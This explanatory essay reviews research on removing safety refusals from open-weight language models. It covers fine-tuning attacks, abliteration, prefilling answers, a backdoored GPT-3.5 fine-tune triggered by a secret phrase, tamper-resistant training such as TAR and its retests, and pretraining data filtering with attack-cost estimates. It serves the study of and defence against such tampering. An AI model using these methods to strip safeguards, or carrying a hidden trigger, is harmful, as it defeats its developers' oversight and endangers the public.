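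Fine-tuning changes a model most where its predictions are furthest from the training examples, which for a safety-trained model learning from harmful examples is the opening of the answer. In the 2024 experiments, such training raised Llama 2's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates to the weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Fine-tuning on ordinary data probably has a weaker version of the same effect, because it trains the model to begin by helping.

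Guo and colleagues examined the internal activity of a model that had lost its refusals after they fine-tuned it on ordinary data. A language model processes text through a series of layers. In the fine-tuned model, the signal in favour of refusing still grew from layer to layer, as it had before, but the signal in favour of complying had grown stronger and exceeded it at the final layer. Copying the final layer's activity from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. The fine-tuned model could still recognise a harmful request, which explains why ten examples could repair it.

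Researchers have also proposed explanations other than shallow refusals. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) also lists evidence that safety depends on a small share of the weights, and that fine-tuning moves a model back towards the behaviour it learned in its much larger initial training. These explanations can all be true at once.

If shallowness is the problem, developers can try to make refusals deeper. The 2024 researchers trained Llama 2 on answers that started harmfully and then turned into refusals. Given five harmful opening tokens, the retrained model continued harmfully only 2.8% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning also weakened its safety less than before, but fine-tuning on harmful examples could still break it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a newer training method whose effect also reaches well past the opening words. Resisting a determined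 person who has the weights is harder, and other defences were built for that purpose.

### Measuring what the refusals were hiding

The danger posed by a model without refusals is limited by what the model knows. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures effective dangerous capability, which is the model's accuracy on questions related to dangerous subjects multiplied by the share of dangerous requests it complies with. The safety gap is this figure after tampering minus the figure before.

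For biological weapons, the researchers measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions that are harmless in themselves, and compliance with 283 open-ended harmful requests. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 models of several sizes on 51 harmful examples.

The largest model, with 405 billion weights, scored 0.85 for accuracy and complied with 3% of the requests before fine-tuning. Its effective dangerous capability was 0.85 × 0.03, or about 0.03. After fine-tuning, its accuracy was still 0.85 but it complied with 80% of the requests, so its effective dangerous capability rose to 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The safety gap is the difference between the two, about 0.65. The table applies the same calculation to the other sizes.

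| Weights in the model | Accuracy after tampering | Compliance, before and after | Effective dangerous capability, before and after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.57 | 2% → 58% | 0.01 → 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 3 billion | 0.67 | 3% → 70% | 0.02 → 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 8 billion | 0.73 | 0% → 73% | 0.00 → 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 70 billion (Llama 3.3) | 0.82 | 18% → 78% | 0.15 → 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 405 billion | 0.85 | 3% → 80% | 0.03 → 0.68 | 0.65 |

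The gap generally grows with model size. The 70-billion-parameter model is an exception because it complied with 18% of the requests before tampering, so tampering had fewer refusals to remove. Its capability after tampering still fits the trend. Qwen models also had larger gaps at larger sizes, partly because the smallest ones refused so few requests before tampering.

Larger models also lost less quality during the harmful fine-tuning. On harmless trivia questions, the smallest Llama model's quality score fell from 0.80 to 0.58, while the largest model's fell from 0.97 to 0.92. Dombrowski and colleagues also tested abliteration, a form of tampering that suppresses refusals without further training, and found that it hardly affected the quality of harmless answers.

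With their refusals intact, the smallest and largest models look almost equally safe, at 0.01 and 0.03. A developer that tests models only in this state before release will therefore miss most of the difference between them. In mid-2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no public evidence that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

Users who mean no harm can cause much of this gap by accident. The researchers fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples with only safe answers, many of them explicit refusals, and its compliance with the biological requests still rose from 0% to 86%. A firm that has filtered harmful content out of its training data still has to test the fine-tuned model.

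The measure is rough. Random guessing would get about a quarter of the multiple-choice questions right, so the scores overstate what small models know. Answering such questions is also much easier than guiding someone through laboratory work, and a model might do worse on the dangerous questions than on the harmless substitutes. The scores are useful for comparing models, but a score of 0.68 does not mean a 68% chance of successful help with a weapon.

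### Do hosted fine-tuning services have the same weakness?

Fine-tuning in the 2023 study removed refusals from both a hosted model and an open-weight one. Gomes (2026) concludes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting the release of weights addresses the wrong problem, because the weakness exists wherever users can fine-tune a model. A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) makes the milder claim that fine-tuning services bring the risks of hosted models closer to those of open-weight ones.

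Gomes is right about OpenAI's 2023 fine-tuning service, which accepted all 100 of the openly harmful examples. But OpenAI could have screened them much better with GPT-4, which it already had and which flagged every one when the researchers asked it to judge them. Nobody can screen the data that people use to fine-tune Llama 2 on their own machines.

Screening the training data will not stop everyone. It missed the obedience examples, and *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes later attacks in which each training example looks innocent on its own. A host can also test the finished model before letting the customer use it, but a customer can get around that too. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to misbehave only when a request contained a secret phrase. It gave harmful answers to 4.2% of the ordinary test instructions and 63.3% of those with the phrase.

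A host also controls the training itself, so it can limit how far fine-tuning shifts the opening words of answers. Someone who has the weights can train without this limit. In the 2024 experiments, the limit kept Llama 2's rate of harmful answers at 4.6% after training on 100 harmful examples, compared with 88.9% after normal training. With ordinary data, the restricted model learned to summarise conversations almost as well as the unrestricted one.

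The host also runs the model after fine-tuning, so its filters and account monitoring can cover the fine-tuned version even if screening and testing both failed. A host that neglects these measures offers little more protection than an open-weight developer. Still, an attacker using a hosted model has to get past all of them and stay unnoticed, whereas someone with the weights only has to remove the refusals once.

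This reply does not address a separate argument Gomes makes. He expects restrictions on open weights to push some users towards smuggled hardware, foreign providers and other channels that are harder to supervise, and to leave poorer countries dependent on a few foreign companies. Those problems would exist even if every hosted fine-tuning service were perfectly secure.

A host can also stop offering fine-tuning altogether, as OpenAI is now doing. According to a notice quoted in the developer forum post *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, existing active customers can start new training jobs only until 6 January 2027. Models they have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models. The customer who posted the notice suspected that OpenAI wanted to save money and complained about losing one of the service's main attractions. Meta could not end the fine-tuning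 of Llama 2 in this way, either for attackers or for honest users.

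## Training meant to resist tampering, and how it fared when retested

Ordinary refusal training stops working after a few fine-tuning steps, each of which updates the model's weights once. Since 2022, researchers have tried to train models whose safeguards last longer. They want to make harmful fine-tuning hard while keeping useful fine-tuning easy, such as when a clinic trains a model on its own documents.

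No defence against tampering can be absolute, because anyone with enough money could train a new model from scratch without the safeguards. Researchers therefore measure tamper resistance by how much work it takes to remove a safeguard, usually counted in fine-tuning steps. The defence also has to leave the model useful, since overwriting the weights with random numbers would stop all misuse but make the model useless.

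### Early proposals

*Self-Destructing Models* (2022) presents a training method meant to increase the computing power, data and skill an attacker needs to adapt a model to one chosen harmful task, while keeping the model useful for its intended purpose. The researchers proposed using it alongside licences and access restrictions, since they thought no single measure could prevent misuse. They worked with an older kind of language model, used mainly to analyse text.

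*Representation Noising* (2024) applies a different idea to models that generate text. Each layer of a language model turns the text it reads into a set of numbers called a representation. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), the method trains the model to get worse at predicting harmful text while keeping its performance on harmless tasks and turning harmful text into representations that look like random noise. This should leave an attacker little from which to rebuild the harmful abilities. The developers reported that a Llama 2 model trained this way still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. They acknowledged that an attacker could break the defence by changing the weights more at each training step.

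In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) sort fifteen defences into two groups. Anchoring defences, which include representation noising, try to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. Self-destruction defences let the model learn it but try to make that training ruin the model's general abilities, so that the model is useless to the attacker.

### How TAR trains against a simulated attacker

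*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), a defence that later researchers have repeatedly tested. TAR repeatedly attacks the model during training and corrects its weights after each attack.

They started with a version of Llama 3 that has 8 billion weights and gave it an ordinary safeguard, which scrambled its internal representations of dangerous text. This safeguard did not need to resist tampering. The resistance was meant to come from the next stage, which has two loops:

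1. In the inner loop, a simulated attacker takes a copy of the model and fine-tunes it for 64 steps to recover the dangerous knowledge.
2. In the outer loop, the training program measures how far the attack succeeded and adjusts the original weights so that a similar attack would do worse. It then discards the copy and begins again.

The researchers ran the outer loop 750 times, with attacks that used different data. In simplified notation, they were looking for the weights θ that minimise

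*a* · E[*T*(attack(θ))] + *b* · *R*(θ)

attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack. *T* is a penalty that is high when the attacked copy has recovered dangerous knowledge, and E means the average over many attacks. *R* penalizes the loss of ordinary ability. It rises when the model predicts harmless text less well, or when its representations of that text drift from their starting values. The numbers *a* and *b* set the balance between resistance and usefulness. Tamirisa and colleagues set *b* to 1 and *a* to 3 or 4, depending on the subject.

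The strength of the defence depended heavily on the choice of *T*. The obvious choice, rewarding the model whenever the attacker's copy predicted dangerous text badly, trained it to disrupt only the first few steps of the attack, and the attacker soon recovered. The researchers got better results by rewarding it when the copy's predictions of the next word in a dangerous text were as uncertain as possible. With this choice, the defence eventually held for all 64 steps.

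TAR also uses an approximation, calculating the correction for the attacked copy and applying it to the original, because calculating exactly how each original weight affects the outcome of a whole attack may be impractical.

### What TAR's developers reported

Tamirisa and colleagues tested the defended models on WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions test expert knowledge related to weapons without directly asking for anything dangerous, and guessing scores 25%. The researchers attacked each model with up to 26 variations of fine-tuning. By default, each attack ran for 500 steps, about eight times as long as the simulated attacks. The table compares TAR with LLMU, the earlier method that did best after the attacks.

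| Subject | Accuracy with no defence | TAR before attack | TAR after attacks (average) | LLMU after attacks (average) | General knowledge, without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

By these figures, TAR did far better than earlier methods, though it lowered the model's general-knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 percentage points. An earlier version of the paper claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, while the final version claims resistance to hundreds.

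A second version of TAR, meant to preserve refusals, was much less effective. After tampering, jailbreaks succeeded 72.5% of the time against ordinary Llama 3 and 62% to 64% of the time against the TAR version (the paper gives two figures). TAR training also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3, before any tampering.

Tamirisa and colleagues also reported that TAR was weaker against LoRA, a lighter form of fine-tuning that many firms use, and against some settings not covered in its training. They expected later work to fix these weaknesses easily.

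### The 2025 retest

Xiangyu Qi, who had led the 2023 study of fine-tuning Llama 2, then helped retest both representation noising and TAR. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested the defended models that the original developers had published, mostly with attacks that the developers had claimed the models could resist. They tested the version of TAR that restricts biology knowledge.

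They began by repeating attacks. The original code for representation noising presented the training examples in the same order every time, so they shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three settings, the most successful run made the defended model almost as harmful as ordinary Llama 2 after the same attack. They also reran three of the TAR developers' attacks. The developers had reported that two failed completely and the third raised accuracy on the biology questions to about 45%. In the retest, the best run of each attack scored above 60%, close to the undefended model's accuracy.

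The developers' figures fell within the range of the repeated runs, so those results were genuine. But an attacker can try several times and keep the best result, so security depends on the run in which the safeguard performed worst.

Other small changes to the tests also changed the results. When Qi and colleagues replaced the developers' training software with the standard version from Hugging Face, attacks succeeded more consistently, and a model trained with representation noising resisted them no better than ordinary Llama 2. TAR failed reliably when they made the first updates to the weights smaller. They suspect that TAR worked largely by making those first updates so large that they wrecked the model, which would mean the defence depended on the attacker training carelessly.

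One weakness in TAR appeared without any tampering. The first published version scored about 25% on the biology questions, roughly what guessing would produce. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama 3's usual chat format and read the full answers, it scored over 45%. TAR's developers fixed this in a second version, but that version was too cautious with harmless biology questions. Qi and colleagues also found that TAR had made the model answer some harmful requests, outside the subject TAR targeted, that the original model would have refused.

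The most important finding was that both defences had apparently hidden dangerous knowledge in the model's weights, although their developers meant to remove it. The knowledge came back after fine-tuning on material that did not contain it. With representation noising, the model regained much of its willingness and ability to answer harmful questions after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. With TAR, it largely recovered its accuracy on the dangerous subjects after the researchers fine-tuned it on the biology texts that it was supposed to remember.

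Qi and colleagues also objected to judging a defence by its average result. Of the 28 attacks in the version of the TAR paper they examined, 20 were variations on one method with the same data, and only two used LoRA. The LoRA attacks largely broke the defence but hardly affected the average.

Their main recommendation is to say exactly what a defence is supposed to resist. They compare this with the rating of safes. A safe with a TL-15 rating can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, and the rating makes no promise about other tools or a longer attack. Within the stated limits, they want researchers to:

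- design attacks against the particular defence, as an attacker would
- repeat each attack with different random choices
- report the worst result as well as the average
- measure safety in several ways and look for side effects on ordinary use.

### Larger tests in 2026

Qi and colleagues looked closely at two defences. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) automated the search for successful attacks to allow a broader comparison. They tested 21 versions of open-weight models, including five with published defences, against nine forms of tampering. For each form, they usually tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. This condition excludes models that answer every harmful request but have become too incompetent to help.

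Scores ranged from 0 to 1 according to how far an answer helped with the harmful request. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one form of tampering. TAR lowered the worst score from 0.88 to 0.76. However, even before any attack, the TAR model answered only about 18% of the general questions correctly, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Eight percentage points of that loss came from wrongly formatted answers, and the rest came from incorrect ones.

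Hossain and colleagues themselves also applied seven defences to three models. None held up against the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. A February 2026 abstract of *TamperBench* named Triplet as the leading defence, but the version published in August says that current defences largely fail.

Some defences helped against weaker attacks. The researchers limited one attack to 64 steps and made only 2% of its training data harmful, then adjusted two defences to resist it. One, Booster, cut a Qwen model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07, but cut a Llama model's score only from 0.56 to 0.41. Against the full-strength attack, neither defence kept any of the three models' scores below 0.82.

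Zloczower and colleagues made an even simpler change by letting the attacker train for longer. They built six defences into each of four models with 7 or 8 billion weights, then fine-tuned every model on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes, or 3,375 steps. The model became more harmful in all 72 defended runs. At the strongest setting, the six defended versions of one Llama model scored between 0.515 and 0.527, while the undefended version scored 0.528.

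The attacker did not always get a useful model. One defence, VAA, kept the Zephyr model's harmfulness below 0.07 throughout the attack, but it had already cut the model's score on general questions from 0.664 to 0.425. With VAA on a Qwen model, harmfulness rose to 0.241 while the general score fell from 0.455 to 0.255. In most of the 72 runs, though, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, as it did in undefended models. No run was repeated, so the smaller differences between defences may be due to chance.

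### Tampering without further training

Defences built against fine-tuning may not stop an attacker who uses another method. The base model already contains a good deal of information about many harmful subjects, so an attacker may only need to stop it from refusing. Abliteration suppresses refusals directly. A person who runs the model can also write the first words of its answer, which exploits the fact that refusal training mainly affects those words.

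*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tests both methods on TAR and on SEAM, a newer self-destruction defence. SEAM trains the model so that fine-tuning it to be better at harmful tasks also makes it worse at harmless ones. The table shows how often abliteration got a harmful answer from a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights. The researchers tried 96 settings of the attack on each request and counted it as a success if any setting worked. They also tested a single setting, chosen in advance using other requests.

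| Defence | Harmful answers with no attack | After abliteration, any of 96 settings | After abliteration, one setting | General knowledge before attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 13% | 85% | not reported | 68.0% |
| SEAM | 2% | 73% | 58% | 63.0% |
| TAR | 5% | 26% | 6% | 47.4% |

SEAM offered little protection against abliteration because its penalty applies to fine-tuning, which abliteration doesn't involve. Writing the first words of the answer was much less effective on this model, raising its rate of harmful answers only from 2% to 6%.

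The evidence for TAR is inconsistent, although TAR looks much stronger in the table. On two other sets of harmful requests, the paper reports conflicting success rates for what appears to be the same attack on TAR, with 62% and 68% on one set and 33% and 77% on the other. In a separate experiment with the same kind of model, abliteration succeeded 83% of the time. TAR also lowered the model's general knowledge score by about 20 points, and a less capable model may produce fewer answers that count as harmful.

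Another 2026 study, *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, covered a wider range of safeguards. It tested three models: Qwen3.5-9B; SafeLM, a small model whose developers had built safety into its initial training; and a small Llama model with a self-destruction defence. Without further training, the researchers manipulated either the prompts or the models' internal representations. Both approaches substantially increased the rate of harmful answers on safety tests. The researchers recommend testing models against both approaches, as well as against changes to the weights, before release.

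Kuo and colleagues tried to fix the weakness by extending TAR's basic idea. Their method simulates abliteration during training and corrects the model after each attempt. On a small Gemma model, it cut abliteration's success rate from 93% to 49%. They also combined it with TAR on the larger Llama model. Fine-tuning then succeeded 43% of the time instead of 77%, and abliteration 67% instead of 99%. The combination worked better than either defence alone, but an attacker would still succeed often.

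Developers could keep adding known attacks to their training in this way, though there are many. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists eight kinds of change users can make to a model, including compressing it and merging it with another. It concludes that current safeguards typically fail across this range.

### What a higher cost is worth

Tamper resistance still has some value despite these results. Developers have often reported that their defences survive thousands or tens of thousands of steps. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the best methods for removing knowledge withstand several hundred when other researchers attack them. This is still better than ordinary refusal training, which can fail within ten.

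The extra work would deter some people, particularly those without technical skills. But it has to be done only once, because a skilled person who removes a safeguard can publish the modified model for everyone else to download. A defence that takes an attacker a day to remove may therefore delay widespread misuse by little more than a day.

Tampering may also come to require less effort. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, points out that an attacker can ask a capable model for help with the engineering. If AI does most of that work, a defence that relies on the attacker's lack of skill loses much of its value, and the main remaining obstacle is the price of computing power.

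There is a stronger case for these defences when nobody is trying to defeat them. A firm that fine-tunes a model in good faith won't search through dozens of settings for the one that does the most damage. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, a defence called CRL lowered the average harmfulness score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but made almost no difference against deliberate attacks. Qi and colleagues also think protection against accidental damage would be useful, provided developers don't present it as protection against attackers.

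Even for that purpose, the defences can reduce a model's performance too much. Developers of open-weight models compete with others whose models trail the best hosted ones by only months, and few would accept TAR's loss of 10 to 20 points on a test of general knowledge. SEAM's loss of five points is easier to accept, but SEAM gave little protection against abliteration. It is also unclear how either defence would work on the largest open-weight models, since these studies tested them only on models with at most 9 billion weights.

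Better methods may reduce these costs, but as Zloczower and colleagues put it, the defender still moves first and the attacker second. The developer has to choose a defence before release, while the attacker can study the published weights, decide how long to train and wait for someone to invent a better attack. Qi and colleagues note that researchers who defended image-recognition systems against manipulated pictures had the same difficulty. Leading conferences accepted their defences, which other researchers then broke with slightly different attacks.

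When changing the question format exposed knowledge that TAR was supposed to have restricted, its developers produced a second version, but anyone who preferred the first version could keep it because it had already been published.

More thorough testing before release would catch some of these faults, but only those that testers know how to look for. Kuo and colleagues conclude that a robust defence will have to remove harmful knowledge from the model, because a model that still contains the knowledge but no longer reveals it remains open to simple attacks. Neither of the defences that Qi and colleagues examined had removed the knowledge through training, which is a reason to try keeping it out of the model from the start.

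## Deep Ignorance: leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Jailbreaks and tampering can only bring out what a model has learned. If a developer removes texts on a dangerous subject before pretraining, a model's long initial training, an attacker who wants help with that subject has to teach it to the model first. That should take far more work than switching off a refusal. The developer filters the data once, before release, and doesn't have to maintain the protection afterwards.

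O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on biology in *Deep Ignorance*. The researchers came from the University of Oxford, the UK's AISI and the nonprofit research group EleutherAI. They trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch, one on unfiltered text and the others on filtered text. They measured each model's knowledge of biology relevant to weapons, and how well the filtered models withstood attempts to teach it to them.

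Few groups outside the large companies can afford such an experiment, because the computing contract for the pretraining runs cost $476,000. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told Fortune (2025) that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have the money for this research but avoid revealing details of their pretraining, partly to protect themselves from competitors and partly because of copyright risks.

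### Filtering in two stages

The researchers trained each model on 550 billion tokens, with a higher proportion of scientific papers in the last 50 billion. Having a large language model judge every document would have cost too much, so they combined a cheap check with a more accurate one, as Anthropic does with the guard models on its hosted service.

The first check, which took little computing power, searched each document for 6,178 technical terms that a language model had extracted from 15,231 papers on biology relevant to weapons. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, including about 92% of the web documents, went straight into the training data. A small classifier then processed the rest and removed those it flagged as dangerous in context. Building and running this filter took 0.83% as much computing power as training the model.

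A stricter version left out the classifier and discarded every document the list flagged, 8.4% of the web documents. In the researchers' tests, the list flagged 98% of the documents they wanted to remove, but 42% to 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. The researchers used a few of the remaining documents twice when training the filtered models, so that every model trained on the same amount of text.

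### What the filtered models knew

Deep Ignorance measured dangerous knowledge with the biology questions from WMDP, the multiple-choice test that TAR's developers also used. A model can do well on this test without knowing much biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and three other language models all answered the same 32% of the questions correctly without seeing the question text. Deep Ignorance dropped those questions and added a harder version of the test, which hides the options and checks to which of the four answers the model assigns the highest probability. Random guessing scores about 25% on both versions.

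| Filter | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, options hidden | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Term list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Term list, with the classifier added for the last 50 billion tokens | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Term list and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

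The filtered models did little or no better than guessing when the options were hidden. On the multiple-choice version, they kept some of their advantage over guessing, either because they still knew some of the biology or because they had learned general tricks for multiple-choice tests. Filtering had little effect on general ability. The strictest filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 percentage points, while TAR lowered a different model's score by more than ten.

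Even the unfiltered model was weak. The researchers stopped training once it scored above 50% on the full set of biology questions, whereas the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 scores 72%. The experiment shows that filtering can keep a small model from learning specialist facts, but a stronger model might work some of them out from related science.

### Trying to put the knowledge back

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on biology papers of the kind the filter was meant to remove, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They compared filtering with circuit breaking, a defence added after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. The two had worked about equally well before tampering. Under fine-tuning, the filtered models resisted more than ten times as long as models with defences added later. The researchers left TAR out of the comparison,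 partly because it had proved fragile in earlier tests.

Filtering also remained effective after harmless fine-tuning. Training on Wikipedia articles did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of dangerous biology, but it quickly made circuit breaking ineffective. A firm that fine-tunes a filtered model is therefore unlikely to restore the missing knowledge by accident, unless its own documents cover the subject.

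The researchers also tried to improve on filtering by teaching the model false biology. They had Claude rewrite the dangerous papers with wrong facts and mixed the rewritten papers into the last part of training. This gave no clear benefit and often raised the model's scores on the biology tests. The researchers suspect the false papers still made the model more familiar with the subject, which helped it guess.

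A later retest casts doubt on how much of the resistance comes from missing knowledge. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) report that filtering's advantage could vanish or even reverse after a change that required few resources and left a model's behaviour the same. The published step counts may therefore overstate how long a filtered model would resist a more skilled attacker. However, the retest used short attacks and repeated each only three times.

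### What filtering leaves unprotected

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the summaries. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defences held when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

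This weakness matters more now that people connect models to search engines and document collections. Deep Ignorance argues that anyone who can find a dangerous text with a search tool can also read it without a model's help. That is true of simple facts, but a novice might still need the model to explain a technical paper or apply it to a new problem.

Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. Pratyush Maini and colleagues built SafeLM partly by filtering toxic and harmful text out of its pretraining data, an approach they call safety pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues tested two of that project's models, one filtered and one unfiltered, each with 1.7 billion weights. The filtered model resisted harmful fine-tuning only slightly better, and it was much easier to mislead with a prompt containing examples of harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a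 model needs precise facts from a small share of documents to help with a virus, but can be rude or obey a criminal without special knowledge. Developers who filter their data therefore still have to train the model to refuse.

Data filtering and refusal training can work together. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed individual medical words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents, then trained the models to refuse medical questions. These models refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model given the same refusal training, with no notable increase in refusals of other questions. A model trained without whole medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

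Cybersecurity is probably the hardest subject to filter, because attackers and defenders need the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues list whether filtering can work for it as an open question, since the successful experiments have removed scientific subjects that are easier to separate from the rest of the training data.

Even in biology, a broad filter takes useful knowledge away from doctors and researchers. Rathi and Radford suggest that a company could offer the public a filtered model and give vetted users a complete one, made by further training the filtered model on the missing material. An open-weight developer could release only the filtered model's weights and host the complete model, but the hosted model would need all the upkeep that filtering was meant to avoid.

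Filtering mistakes are also expensive to correct. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that the filter missed dangerous material, and may then have to restart the training.

### Smaller effects at Anthropic and OpenAI

At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filtered model's accuracy on dangerous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on the tests of harmless abilities. Since guessing scores 25%, they describe the result as a cut of a third in what the model knew beyond chance:

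*(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.33*

By the same calculation, the three filters in the table above removed between 42% and 50% of the biology knowledge measured by the multiple-choice test, and between 84% and 100% when the answer options were hidden. Anthropic's filter was therefore weaker, but part of the apparent gap comes from the type of test. Chen and colleagues left fine-tuning to future work, so their result doesn't show whether the filter resists tampering.

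Their experiment also shows that choosing a filter is hard. They compared several classifiers on artificial documents, and a large Claude model with written instructions did best. But when they added it as a second check on real training data, the resulting model did slightly better on the dangerous questions than one trained without a filter. They suspect this happened because real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents.

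OpenAI's result was more discouraging. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that when OpenAI trained gpt-oss, it reused GPT-4o's filters for weapons-related text and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. The researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. After they removed the refusals from both models, the two did about equally well on biology. The researchers concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins", though they thought this might also mean that an attacker would gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology.

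The amount of dangerous text left in the data probably explains much of the difference. If a fact appears in 100 documents and a developer removes half of them, the model still trains on the other 50. The term list in *Deep Ignorance* caught nearly everything it was meant to catch. Rathi and Radford added errors to an accurate filter and found that even a small increase in the error rate made the filter much less effective.

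The models and the tests also differed. gpt-oss is far more capable than the models in the EleutherAI experiment, so it may learn more from each remaining document. OpenAI's biology tests included practical tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory experiments, where general scientific reasoning can make up for missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues and Chen and colleagues each trained the same kind of model with and without the filter, whereas o4-mini is a separate model that may differ from gpt-oss in other ways.

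These explanations are hard to check because, as Casper and colleagues note, companies often don't publish how much data they filtered or how much computing power the filtering took. The results are compatible if filtering works only when it is nearly complete. A developer would then have to discard many harmless documents or pay for a more accurate filter.

### What an attack costs

Fine-tuning steps are a convenient measure for researchers, but an attacker pays in money:

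*attacker's computing cost = number of steps × cost per step*

O'Brien and colleagues report that their fine-tuning attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or 34 chip-hours. At $5 per chip-hour, that costs $170, or roughly $200 at slightly higher prices. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) interprets the 17 hours as the total for all four attacks, and estimates that a run of the most thorough kind took about ten chip-hours and cost $50.

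The pretraining figures support the lower estimate. Training each model on 550 billion tokens took about 15,600 chip-hours, and at that speed 305 million tokens would take about nine. If 10,000 steps cost $50, a defence that lasts 500 steps costs an attacker $2.50 to break. Filtering therefore makes the attack 20 times as expensive, which is a large relative improvement, but it adds only about $47.50 to the attacker's cost.

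The researchers stopped their attacks at 10,000 steps, and restoring all the missing knowledge might take longer. Ten times as many steps would still cost only $500. Pretraining a new model without the filter would cost about $78,000 at the same hourly price, so an attacker would have no reason to spend more than that on computing.

The formula leaves out the cost of finding suitable texts, which may be the larger obstacle. The WMDP tests and accompanying texts cost more than $200,000 to produce. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and get help from experts, and that dangerous material would be harder to collect than the harmless substitute they used. Nobody has measured how good the texts need to be. An attacker who already has suitable texts, or can get by with poor ones, would pay only the $50.

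### Do larger models hold out longer?

Each fine-tuning step costs more on a larger model because there are more weights to update. If a model with 690 billion weights needed the same 10,000 steps as one with 6.9 billion, the attack would cost about 100 times as much, or $5,000. It is less clear whether the larger model would need the same number of steps, and the studies published in 2026 give only part of the answer.

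Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights and found that filtering worked better on the larger ones. After they removed medical words and phrases from the training data, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they instead removed whole documents, as in *Deep Ignorance*, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computing power.

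These factors describe the model before anyone tampers with it. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on medical text, the larger ones needed less training to catch up, relative to their original training. For the largest model, undoing the removal of whole documents took only 1.5 times as much fine-tuning as undoing RMU, a method that tries to erase knowledge after pretraining. Undoing the removal of individual words and phrases took 13 times as much as undoing RMU. The more than tenfold advantage that O'Brien and colleagues found may therefore depend on the subject, the filter or how they measured recovery.

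Maiwald and colleagues studied protein language models, which biologists use to predict protein properties and which developers usually publish as open weights. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion weights. Restoring the lost performance took more computing power for larger models, but cost only $47 to $79 for the largest. Going from 650 million to 3 billion weights multiplied the cost by three to six, roughly in line with the increase in size. This fits the simple estimate of $5,000 for a very large model, but that estimate is for a model far larger than any tested, and results from protein models may not apply to chatbots.

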